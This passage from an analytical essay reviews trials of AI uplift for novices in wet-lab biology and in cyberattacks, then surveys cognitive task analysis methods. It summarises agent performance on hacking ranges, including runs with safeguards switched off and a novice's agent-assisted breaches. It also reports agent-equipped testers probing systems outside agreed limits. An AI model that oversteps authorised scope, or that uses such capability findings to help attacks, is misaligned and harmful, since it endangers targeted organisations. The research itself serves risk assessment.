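The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in cell culture. That gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), even with a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit from models. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison, but 64 people remained in each arm, so there is no sign that access to models affected how many stayed.

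Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two figures differ because the analysis uses people's results on every task to estimate their chances on each one. This is reasonable only if models help with the tasks to a similar degree, which the cloning results give some reason to doubt.

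If a ratio of 1.42 applied to each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the rate of completing all of them (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The observed finishing rates show no such gain, partly because people with models were no better at completing the cloning task.

Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI arm was ahead on every step except the last step of cloning. This result is weaker than it sounds because anyone who completed a late step also counted as having completed the earlier ones, so one early lead could produce several later ones. In addition, the first step of each task was just to start it. In a separate analysis of how far people got, which accounted for this overlap, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

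The AI arm lost an early lead in cloning. In that arm, 22 people reached the halfway mark, compared with 18 in the control arm, but only 12 finished, compared with 14. Some weaker participants may have reached the halfway mark with the models' help and then been unable to finish, as in the example of the jacket's lining. With numbers this small, chance explains the result equally well. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky people could change the trial's main result.

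The trial could easily have missed a large effect. At the control arm's actual finishing rate, it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference therefore shows that models from mid-2025 did not make most novices succeed, but it does not rule out an effect on the few who could.

### What the experts got wrong

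Hong and colleagues based their planning figures on pilot simulations, which were badly wrong about which tasks would be hard. They assumed cloning would be the easiest core task for people without AI models, but its success rate was only a third of that for cell culture. They also assumed models would help most with cloning, by 27 percentage points, and least with cell culture, by 5 points. In the trial, the AI arm was 3 points behind on cloning and 14 points ahead on cell culture.

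Cell culture is reputed to depend on tacit knowledge. People have to keep everything sterile and judge the cells' health by eye, and they traditionally learn both from a mentor. More than half of the control arm learned to do it without a mentor or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, but it was close to the 53% in their own planning figures. It was therefore surprising mainly to people who believed the task depended on tacit knowledge.

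Outside experts were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people who predicted the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but are not necessarily biologists, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell in between.

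These groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, the virologists overestimated the success rate of people without models by a factor of more than four. The former weapons scientists who told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that their work would be easy to repeat made a similar mistake. Experts may therefore be poor judges of how hard a beginner will find a task. The virologists were less wrong about how much models would help, since their two forecasts imply a risk ratio of only 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a ratio of 2.

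The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Another 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If someone repeated the trial, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

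### Why participants preferred video

Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People in the AI arm could choose among several models, which may have split their answers, and they used the models more than any single website. But they still valued videos highly, even with access to some of the best chatbots of 2025. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does.

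If they are right, some know-how is hard to describe but easy to show. This weakens the claim that novices can learn it only from a person beside them. It also limits the uplift from a text-based model, because anyone can watch the videos without the model.

People in the AI arm became less convinced over time that the models were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's disappointment to the models rather than to the tasks. This explanation fits the cloning results, where people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

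Some participants barely used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, not counting images sent to Anthropic's Claude, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. METR therefore warns that the trial measured participants' skill with the models as well as the models' ability. However, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture. The estimate is too rough to rule out a substantial benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

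### How the cloning bottleneck moved

Cloning looked like a task in which models could help a lot, because the first part is done entirely on a computer. Participants had a collection of DNA pieces and information about each one. Before doing anything by hand, they had to work out which pieces to combine and how.

According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most people appeared to have failed at the bench, which would strongly support the view that novices mainly lack hands-on skill.

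Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that people whose requests were counted as correct did not necessarily have a correct plan. Many had requested several pieces at once, only some of them right, and the original coding still counted these requests as correct. A novice could therefore request the right piece but then use a wrong one, and the record of requests would not reveal the mistake.

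The participants' notebooks gave a better measure by recording what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. In that attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces, including the 4 the original coding had already counted as wrong. Another 4 had the right pieces but used a method that could not work. The remaining 29 had a workable plan.

| Step | Original coding | Step success rate | Reanalysis | Step success rate |
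|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 of 77 | 78% | 60 of 77 | 78% |
| Chose the right materials | 56 of 60 | 93% | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Chose a workable method | not counted | – | 29 of 33 | 88% |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 of 56 | 21% | 12 of 29 | 41% |
| Whole task | 12 of 77 | 16% | 12 of 77 | 16% |

The apparent bottleneck differs greatly between the two versions, even though the participants' performance is the same. In the original coding, perfect choices of materials would have raised the share of people who completed the task from 16% to only 17%, while perfect bench work would have raised it to 73%. In the reanalysis, perfect choices of materials and method would have raised it to 32%, and perfect bench work to 38%. Bench work is still the larger bottleneck, but planning matters almost as much. Planning is also easier for a chatbot to improve, because a model can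 do all of it on a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the bench "could be as high as 41%", but that figure should be treated with caution. The 29 people who had a workable plan may also have been better at bench work than the 31 who didn't. The sample is small, so chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%. People could also try repeatedly over several weeks, so the figure isn't the success rate of a single attempt. Someone who found a workable plan only near the end had little time to practise and still counts as having failed at the bench.

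These counts also cover only the AI arm. People in the control arm completed the cloning task slightly more often without a model's advice, so bad advice from models cannot be the whole reason novices found cloning hard. Bad advice may explain why the AI arm did no better, but showing this would require the same counts for both arms.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. SecureBio has a stake in this debate, and Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and the essay that calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth. But the central finding rests on what participants wrote in their notebooks, not on anyone's view of tacit knowledge.

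Even a cautious estimate implies a noticeable gain from better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and the additional 31 had succeeded half as often as the original 29, about 18 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, or 24% of the AI arm compared with 18% of the control arm. The effect on completing all three core tasks could be larger or smaller. However, only 14 people in the AI arm passed the final core task, so even perfect results in cloning could not have raised the number who completed all three from 4 to more than 14 (18%) unless the models also helped with that task.

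### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study recorded a single procedure day by day. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of bench work. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. All ten attempted a common, harmless laboratory procedure that took three days, and each day's work depended on the success of the day before.

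| Stage | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, of those who reached it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, of those who reached it | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues give the control arm's final total as three of five, but they report two finishers, one at the first attempt and one at the second.

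Three times as many people finished on the first attempt with the model as without it, but the numbers are too small to conclude that the model helped. If it had made no difference, the AI arm would still have led by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers accept that the pilot could not produce a statistically significant result and present it mainly as a test of whether such a study is feasible.

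The second day was the bottleneck in both arms. Nine people reached it and only four passed, while everyone who reached the third day finished. The second day's work had several linked stages, so it is unclear from these counts which stages caused the failures, or whether people lacked a fact, a skill or a sense of when to move on.

Participants also had human help. When they were stuck, an expert assisted them, for example by helping them write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This probably raised the success rate in both arms, and it means the pilot doesn't show what novices can do on their own. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the procedure was so easy that it couldn't separate people with a model from those without one. Their proposals for future trials address this, among other problems.

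Their observations of how people used AI are more informative. In early trials of the design, volunteers could talk to a version of ChatGPT and show it video of what they were doing, but they found this distracting and generally went back to written instructions. That version also often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but people said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the experiment.

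These complaints are consistent with YouTube's popularity in Active Site's trial. A video shows someone doing the procedure correctly, whereas the multimodal version of ChatGPT had to interpret an unfamiliar room and give instructions for it. Its confident references to a nonexistent button also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that general instructions often don't fit a particular laboratory.

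### Which views the failures support

There is little support for the view that novices mainly lack published facts. People in the control arm found enough on the web to do about as well as people with models. The right choices in cloning were not on the web, because they depended on the particular pieces that the organisers had supplied, so someone had to work them out. A better model could have helped with this more than a better search engine, which would not have made much difference. If answers that a model works out for the user also count as information, the reanalysis is some of the strongest evidence that novices mainly lack information, since 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up without a workable plan.

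The results for hands-on skill favour SecureBio's position on the simplest techniques. In the warm-up, half of the control arm could measure small amounts of liquid accurately within about three days, and half of the AI arm within about two. Jia and colleagues had estimated that such techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. People who succeeded typically needed eight attempts in the control arm and five in the AI arm. Each attempt had 15 samples, so these results are compatible with Olvera's figure of more than 50 attempts if each sample counts as one. They also show how quickly a beginner can make that many.

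Cell culture took longer. Hong and colleagues estimate that half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45. They needed weeks rather than years, and nobody taught them. But most of these bright students failed at the other two core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for cloning, 17 did not succeed at the bench in the time they had. The hands-on work was therefore difficult, but much more so for some tasks than for others, and a task's reputation did not predict which ones would be hard.

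The notebooks also contain evidence that novices fail to recover from errors. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, and those in the AI arm could ask several models what had gone wrong. Even so, 31 participants were using the wrong pieces or the wrong method when they stopped. Those who had already failed had not traced the failure to their plan. Some may have made only one attempt and had no earlier failure to learn from, so fewer than 31 may have failed to recover from an error. At Los Alamos, six people failed at their first attempt, and only two of them succeeded at the second, even after guidance from an expert.

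Active Site's trial tested integration least of all, because the organisers had already divided the project into tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials. The only planning left to participants was choosing DNA pieces and a method that would work together, and about half of those who tried this with a model's help got it wrong. At Los Alamos, where each day's work depended on the previous day's, participants also began with a complete set of materials and a defined goal. Novices who had to choose the project, set up a laboratory and connect the tasks themselves would presumably have finished even less often, with or without a model.

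## What limits novices in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks take place mostly on computers, so the bench skills that novices lacked in the laboratory don't matter. Feedback also tends to come within seconds instead of days, and an agent can do the work for the user. If models helped so little in biology mainly because novices lacked bench skills, they should help novices far more in cybersecurity. The chatbots of 2024 and 2025 did not clearly do so. The agents of 2026 can complete many practice attacks unaided, but few public trials have measured what novices achieve with them.

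### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of Meta's language model Llama 3 405B with 62 volunteers from the company's staff. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were novices with technical backgrounds but no expertise in security. Everyone spent an hour on a practice attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama. The researchers counted how many phases each person completed, from gathering information and finding a weakness to exploiting it and gaining further control.

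With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Individual results varied so much that neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole attack in either hour, so a trial that counted only finished attacks could not have measured any effect on novices.

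If the model saved novices time, it seems to have done so in phases they would soon have finished anyway, rather than in the phase that held them up most. One expert thought the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific way into a system.

The trial had no separate control arm. Everyone worked without the model first, so novices may have improved simply because they had practised for an hour. Wan and colleagues also suspect that some things held people back in the second hour, such as meetings and a reluctance to interrupt the model's answers while observers were recording them. The study could have detected only a very large effect.

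### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute and run at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 157 people, half to an AI arm and half to a control arm. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three practice attacks, each running from the first step to the final goal. The AI arm used chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

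On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the trial's estimated effects on completion rates were not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can easily miss an 18-point effect. With 40 novices in each arm and completion rates of around 30%, for example, the margin of error on the difference between arms would be about 20 points either way. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI (a floor effect).

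AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. The trial cannot separate these two effects. An effect from skills would support the view that novices mainly lack information. Motivation matters for dangerous tasks too, because a would-be attacker who gives up on the first day never reaches the later obstacles. Active Site's cloning task showed a similar pattern, with the AI arm ahead at the halfway mark but not at the end.

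Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. The few novices who finished without AI may have been unusually able, in which case the model's true effect on speed would be larger.

Refusals may also have reduced the benefit. Half of the people in the AI arm had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND's result therefore applies to people using chatbots with safeguards, unlike Active Site's, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might gain more.

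Both trials suggest that novices gain more than experienced people, but results from a large contest suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The organiser also had a commercial interest in the subject, and presented the results to corporate security chiefs in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*.

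Other public studies provide even less evidence about the average novice. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner with an agent for almost a year and compared the beginner's performance with that of 29 earlier contestants. With only one participant, the study can't separate the agent's help from the person's talent or what they learned during that time.

### Experts' estimates of each phase

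There have been few trials of whole attacks, so several groups have asked experts which phases are hardest. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines where AI would cut an attacker's costs most. It lists seven common types of attack, drawn partly from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and divides each into seven phases.

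Ten security experts at Google then studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each phase, they estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any phase that needed at least 10% of the attack's total cost, so an attack could have several. Preparing the means of attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven cases and took 19% on average.

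With only 13 cases, one unusual attack can distort an average. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 with one outlier excluded. One or two experts made the estimates for each case, although a second expert always reviewed the result.

This definition picks out the phases that take an expert a lot of resources, which may not be the phases that stop a novice. A tailor might spend half of the working time cutting a jacket and a twentieth setting the sleeves. By DeepMind's rule, setting the sleeves would not be a bottleneck, even if most beginners failed at it. The resources needed for each phase also add up, whereas the success rates multiply. If AI removed the need for resources in a phase that takes 36% of the total, the same budget would cover about 1.6 times as many attacks. That would matter a great deal for criminals who already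 have the skills, but it doesn't show how many more people would become able to attack.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a bottleneck as a step with a very low chance of success without a language model, which fits novices better. This still differs from the definition based on the chance of finishing, because a very hard step may not be the one whose improvement would help most.

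*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the most detailed published estimates, using nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model combines estimates of how many people would try, how often they would attack, how likely the steps are to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do. This separates effects that can be lumped together as "uplift", since AI might make each attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks, or let attackers target better-defended victims.

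A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the procedure. The modellers first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if an AI model reached a certain score on a benchmark. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to give a range for the total risk. For the nine cyber risk models, the estimates came from a panel of human experts, who revised theirs over several rounds, and from language models that played the part of experts.

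The simulation shows how uncertain the experts are, but it cannot correct a mistake they share. Estimates for cyberattacks could be as wrong as the planning figures for Active Site's trial, and there are almost no trials to check them against. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* acknowledges that early models must rely heavily on expert judgment and proposes gradually replacing some of it with uplift studies. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models one kind of attack in depth, notes that few such models have been published.

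### Agents on the same challenges

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges from the human trial to an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People with chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

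They conclude that anyone who can install such an agent could now do the same. No novices took part in the retest, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one. An agent can read the details directly from the computer and act on its own suggestions, so it depends much less on what the user notices and reports than the chatbots in the British medical trial did.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a better-protected network with no deliberate route for an attacker. Those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took 15.4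 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models had to find weaknesses, test their ideas and repair their own tools, so they did much of the error recovery and integration that a novice would struggle with. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network setup gave them an easier start than the institute intended. No human defenders responded to the attack. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

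### Does the novice's skill still matter?

If an agent can do every step of an attack, a novice's own success rates at those steps hardly affect the outcome. The remaining limits are whether the person can get a capable model and whether they want to attack someone. In the clearest real example, which Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, an inexperienced attacker broke into 14 companies using agents that did most of the work.

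Restricted access to AI models is an obstacle for novices, though perhaps a temporary one. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* reported that in October 2026 every leading American provider it tested restricted autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Models with downloadable weights are harder to restrict. In 2025 tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber capabilities. AISI later found a narrower gap, but its comparison did not include the large advances that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

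Intent is harder to measure than capability. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability tests are a poor guide to danger unless researchers also study whether attackers would adopt a model and what they would gain from it. A novice may be able to carry out an attack but have no reason to, and a criminal may stick with a method that already works.

People who think skill still matters say attackers need it to choose goals, judge when to change course and avoid detection. The best evidence on judgment comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight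 hours to test an identical practice network. The researchers also let the agent try once by itself.

| Result | Without a model | With a model | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Made findings in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the agreed limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

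All 40 people gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, so the bottleneck was getting further in. The model raised the success rate at that step from 15% to 65%, a risk ratio of 4.3. RAND found instead that chatbots helped novices most at the start. The results probably differ because these testers already knew how to start.

The agent found more weaknesses than the average person in either group but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one system that looked promising but gave it no way in. When another agent stalled on the same system, its tester told it to try a different one, and it then got into the network. Another agent reported that it had run out of options, but its tester insisted on a broader search, which succeeded. A different tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. In the two successful cases, the testers helped by doubting the model and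 choosing where to spend time, which novices in the biology studies often failed to do.

These examples don't show that a novice would have failed, because none of the comparisons involved novices. The agent also had only one solo attempt, so it could have failed by chance even if it would normally get inside half the time. Different models later broke into the AI Security Institute's network without any guidance, so the need for human judgment may shrink as models improve. However, those models were given a narrow goal, while the testers had to decide for themselves what was worth pursuing.

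Expertise wasn't always an advantage with the model, and the person with the highest individual score worked without the model. People who used it also had to deal with its mistakes. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from people with the model, compared with about a fifth from people without it.

Detection may be the more lasting limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in two groups of attack tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On tasks that required avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An early 2025 model tested by DeepMind had a 40% success rate at avoiding detection, one of its better skills, and about 6% at exploiting weaknesses. The tests differ, but they suggest that models have improved much faster at breaking in than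 at staying hidden.

It is hard to tell from most simulated networks how much the need to avoid detection limits novices. The weakly defended network that Mythos Preview completed had no active defenders, and AISI acknowledges that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. An attacker may not know when a mistake has alerted a defender, and agents can make such mistakes more likely. The testers with a model made 505 attempts on systems outside the agreed limits, compared with 8 by those without one. Criminals have no agreed limits, but unnecessary activity gives defenders more to notice.

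Reports of real attacks give this view some support. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), a security researcher says that attackers who rely on AI have made many mistakes and shown little sign of greater sophistication. The novice who broke into 14 companies also left serious gaps in his work. But investigators are more likely to learn about careless attackers than careful ones. That novice had also already broken in, so poor judgment about detection may get an attacker caught without preventing the harm.

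Defenders can use models too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little expertise became significantly better at recognising intrusions when they worked with a language model. A test against a passive network leaves out this improvement, so it may overstate how much AI increases the chance of a successful attack. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

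## Cognitive task analysis: how it works and how well

Counting how many novices pass each step shows where they stop but often not why, as on the second day of the Los Alamos pilot. Researchers use cognitive task analysis to find the cues, decisions and knowledge that a list of steps leaves out. The term appeared in the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and leaving people more of the thinking. It now covers more than 100 methods, according to *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026).

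### Why experts leave things out

Asking skilled people what they know is unreliable because practice makes their work automatic. A beginner setting a sleeve thinks about every pin, but after several hundred sleeves, the separate steps merge into a single action. A tailor who no longer has conscious access to those steps may tell an apprentice only to pin the sleeve and sew it.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much three surgeons left out when they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers filmed each surgeon teaching a junior doctor with little experience of the procedure, and told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and tried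 to add anything they had missed. An interviewer then went through the film with each of them, asking about every decision. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, then checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
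| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The surgeons did worst at explaining how to do the steps, which is what a learner would need most. Surgeon C named half of the steps but explained how to do only about a quarter of them.

These figures probably overstate how much the surgeons could no longer consciously recall. The list came from the same three surgeons, because Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted standard. A surgeon who left out a step may work differently from the other two. Some steps, such as obtaining the patient's consent, may also have seemed too obvious to mention.

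Sullivan, Clark and others later studied an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), they report that three experts teaching it left out an average of 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. This time the researchers also measured how much an interviewer could recover. The experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items on the full list without prompting, and 31 with it.

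Questions therefore recovered 11 of the 26 items that the average expert had left out, but a third of the list was still missing, so researchers interview several experts. If each of three experts omitted a random third of the items, together they would miss only about 4%. In practice they would miss more, because the steps that one expert no longer notices are often automatic for the others too.

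Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that experts in various fields leave out critical information about their judgments and decisions. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that written instructions are incomplete. It also partly supports Brent and McKelvey, since an interviewer could get experts to put much of the missing knowledge into words. However, someone has to ask the right questions first, and a chatbot trained on experts' manuals may repeat the gaps in them.

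### Four ways to study a skilled task

The British psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed hierarchical task analysis, the oldest of the main methods, in the 1960s. An analyst starts with the overall goal and asks what a person must do to achieve it, then asks the same about each part. For example, making a jacket involves cutting, joining, setting the sleeves and fitting the lining. Setting the sleeves in turn involves marking, pinning, checking and sewing. The analyst also writes a plan for each group of steps, such as "pin and check until the sleeve hangs straight, then sew". Annett and Duncan proposed that analysts stop dividing a step when the chance of failing at it, multiplied by the severity of the consequences, is acceptably low.

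Analysts get this information from manuals, interviews and observation. For *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy*, surgeons planned to use recordings of ten operations to work out the best technique and its acceptable variations. Such an analysis produces a tree of goals and steps, which may differ for each member of a team. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* similarly divides a spinal operation into six main steps, each with smaller ones. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 of their roughly 20 smaller steps, but anaesthetists shared only five with either group.

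A tree of this kind shows clearly how the steps fit together. It is weaker on perception and judgment, because it can include a step like "check that the sleeve hangs straight" without explaining what a straight sleeve looks like.

The critical decision method fills much of that gap. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, describe it as a variant of an older technique for studying critical incidents. They developed it while working with fire commanders, who often had to decide within moments. The interviewer asks an expert to recall a real case that was difficult or unusual, and together they build a timeline of it. They then go back over each decision, and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it seemed to mean, and why the expert acted as they did. An interview can take two hours.

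Researchers use these interviews to produce lists of critical cues, diagrams of how the expert's understanding changed, and a classification of the ways experts reached decisions. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that expertise often shows only in rare problems that textbooks don't cover. The method is therefore well suited to studying error recovery, which routine cases may never require.

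It reveals little about routine steps, though a novice may fail at those first. It also depends on memory. Militello cites research in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after the first interview. This is evidence that people's accounts are consistent, but a consistent account can still be mistaken.

The critical decision method takes practice to use well, so the US Navy paid for a simpler approach that its course designers could learn quickly. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes three interviews. In the first, the expert divides the task into three to six steps and picks out those that require difficult thinking. In the second, the interviewer asks for examples of particular kinds of skill, such as noticing what others miss, improvising or predicting what happens next, and then asks,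 for each one, which cues and strategies the expert used and why a less experienced person would find it hard. In the third, the expert works through a challenging scenario, which can be just a page of text, and explains what they would do at each point, why, and what mistakes a novice might make.

The analyst then combines the answers from several experts in a table. These examples come from an interview with a fire commander about search and rescue.

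| Difficult part | What an expert does | Why novices struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to search after an explosion | Starts where people are most likely to be, while considering the rescuers' safety | Their training tells them to start at the source and work outwards |
| Hearing a victim | Stops, holds their breath and listens for breathing, crying or falling objects | They don't know which sounds to listen for, and their own breathing apparatus is noisy |
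| Understanding the whole scene | Considers the hazard, the likely victims and the ways in and out | They concentrate on one thing, such as the victims |

A hierarchical task analysis might reduce all three rows to "search the building". But Militello and colleagues suspect that the shorter interviews produce more superficial information than the critical decision method does.

In think-aloud studies, people say whatever passes through their minds while doing a task in front of a researcher. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out the theory behind this method in the 1980s, argued that voicing thoughts hardly changes them, but having to explain them does. Researchers should therefore remind silent participants to keep talking, but not ask for reasons. The next stage is protocol analysis, which *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive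 task analysis techniques* defines as sorting people's statements into categories by function. For a tailor, the categories might be noticing a fault, planning a step and checking the result.

Think-aloud records show the order in which thoughts occurred, which people often misremember. But they miss whatever has become automatic, because there is no conscious thought to report. The colonoscopy surgeons left out at least half of the explanations while thinking aloud, but they were also teaching, which Ericsson and Simon would have regarded as a different task. The method may work better with novices, who still have to think about each step.

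### From interviews to a lesson

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately to develop teaching materials for the same airway procedure. They asked about the goal, the equipment, the main steps, the reasons for and against doing the procedure, the options at each decision and the standard for success. They wrote up each surgeon's account and sent it back for correction, then merged the six accounts into one document, which all the surgeons reviewed.

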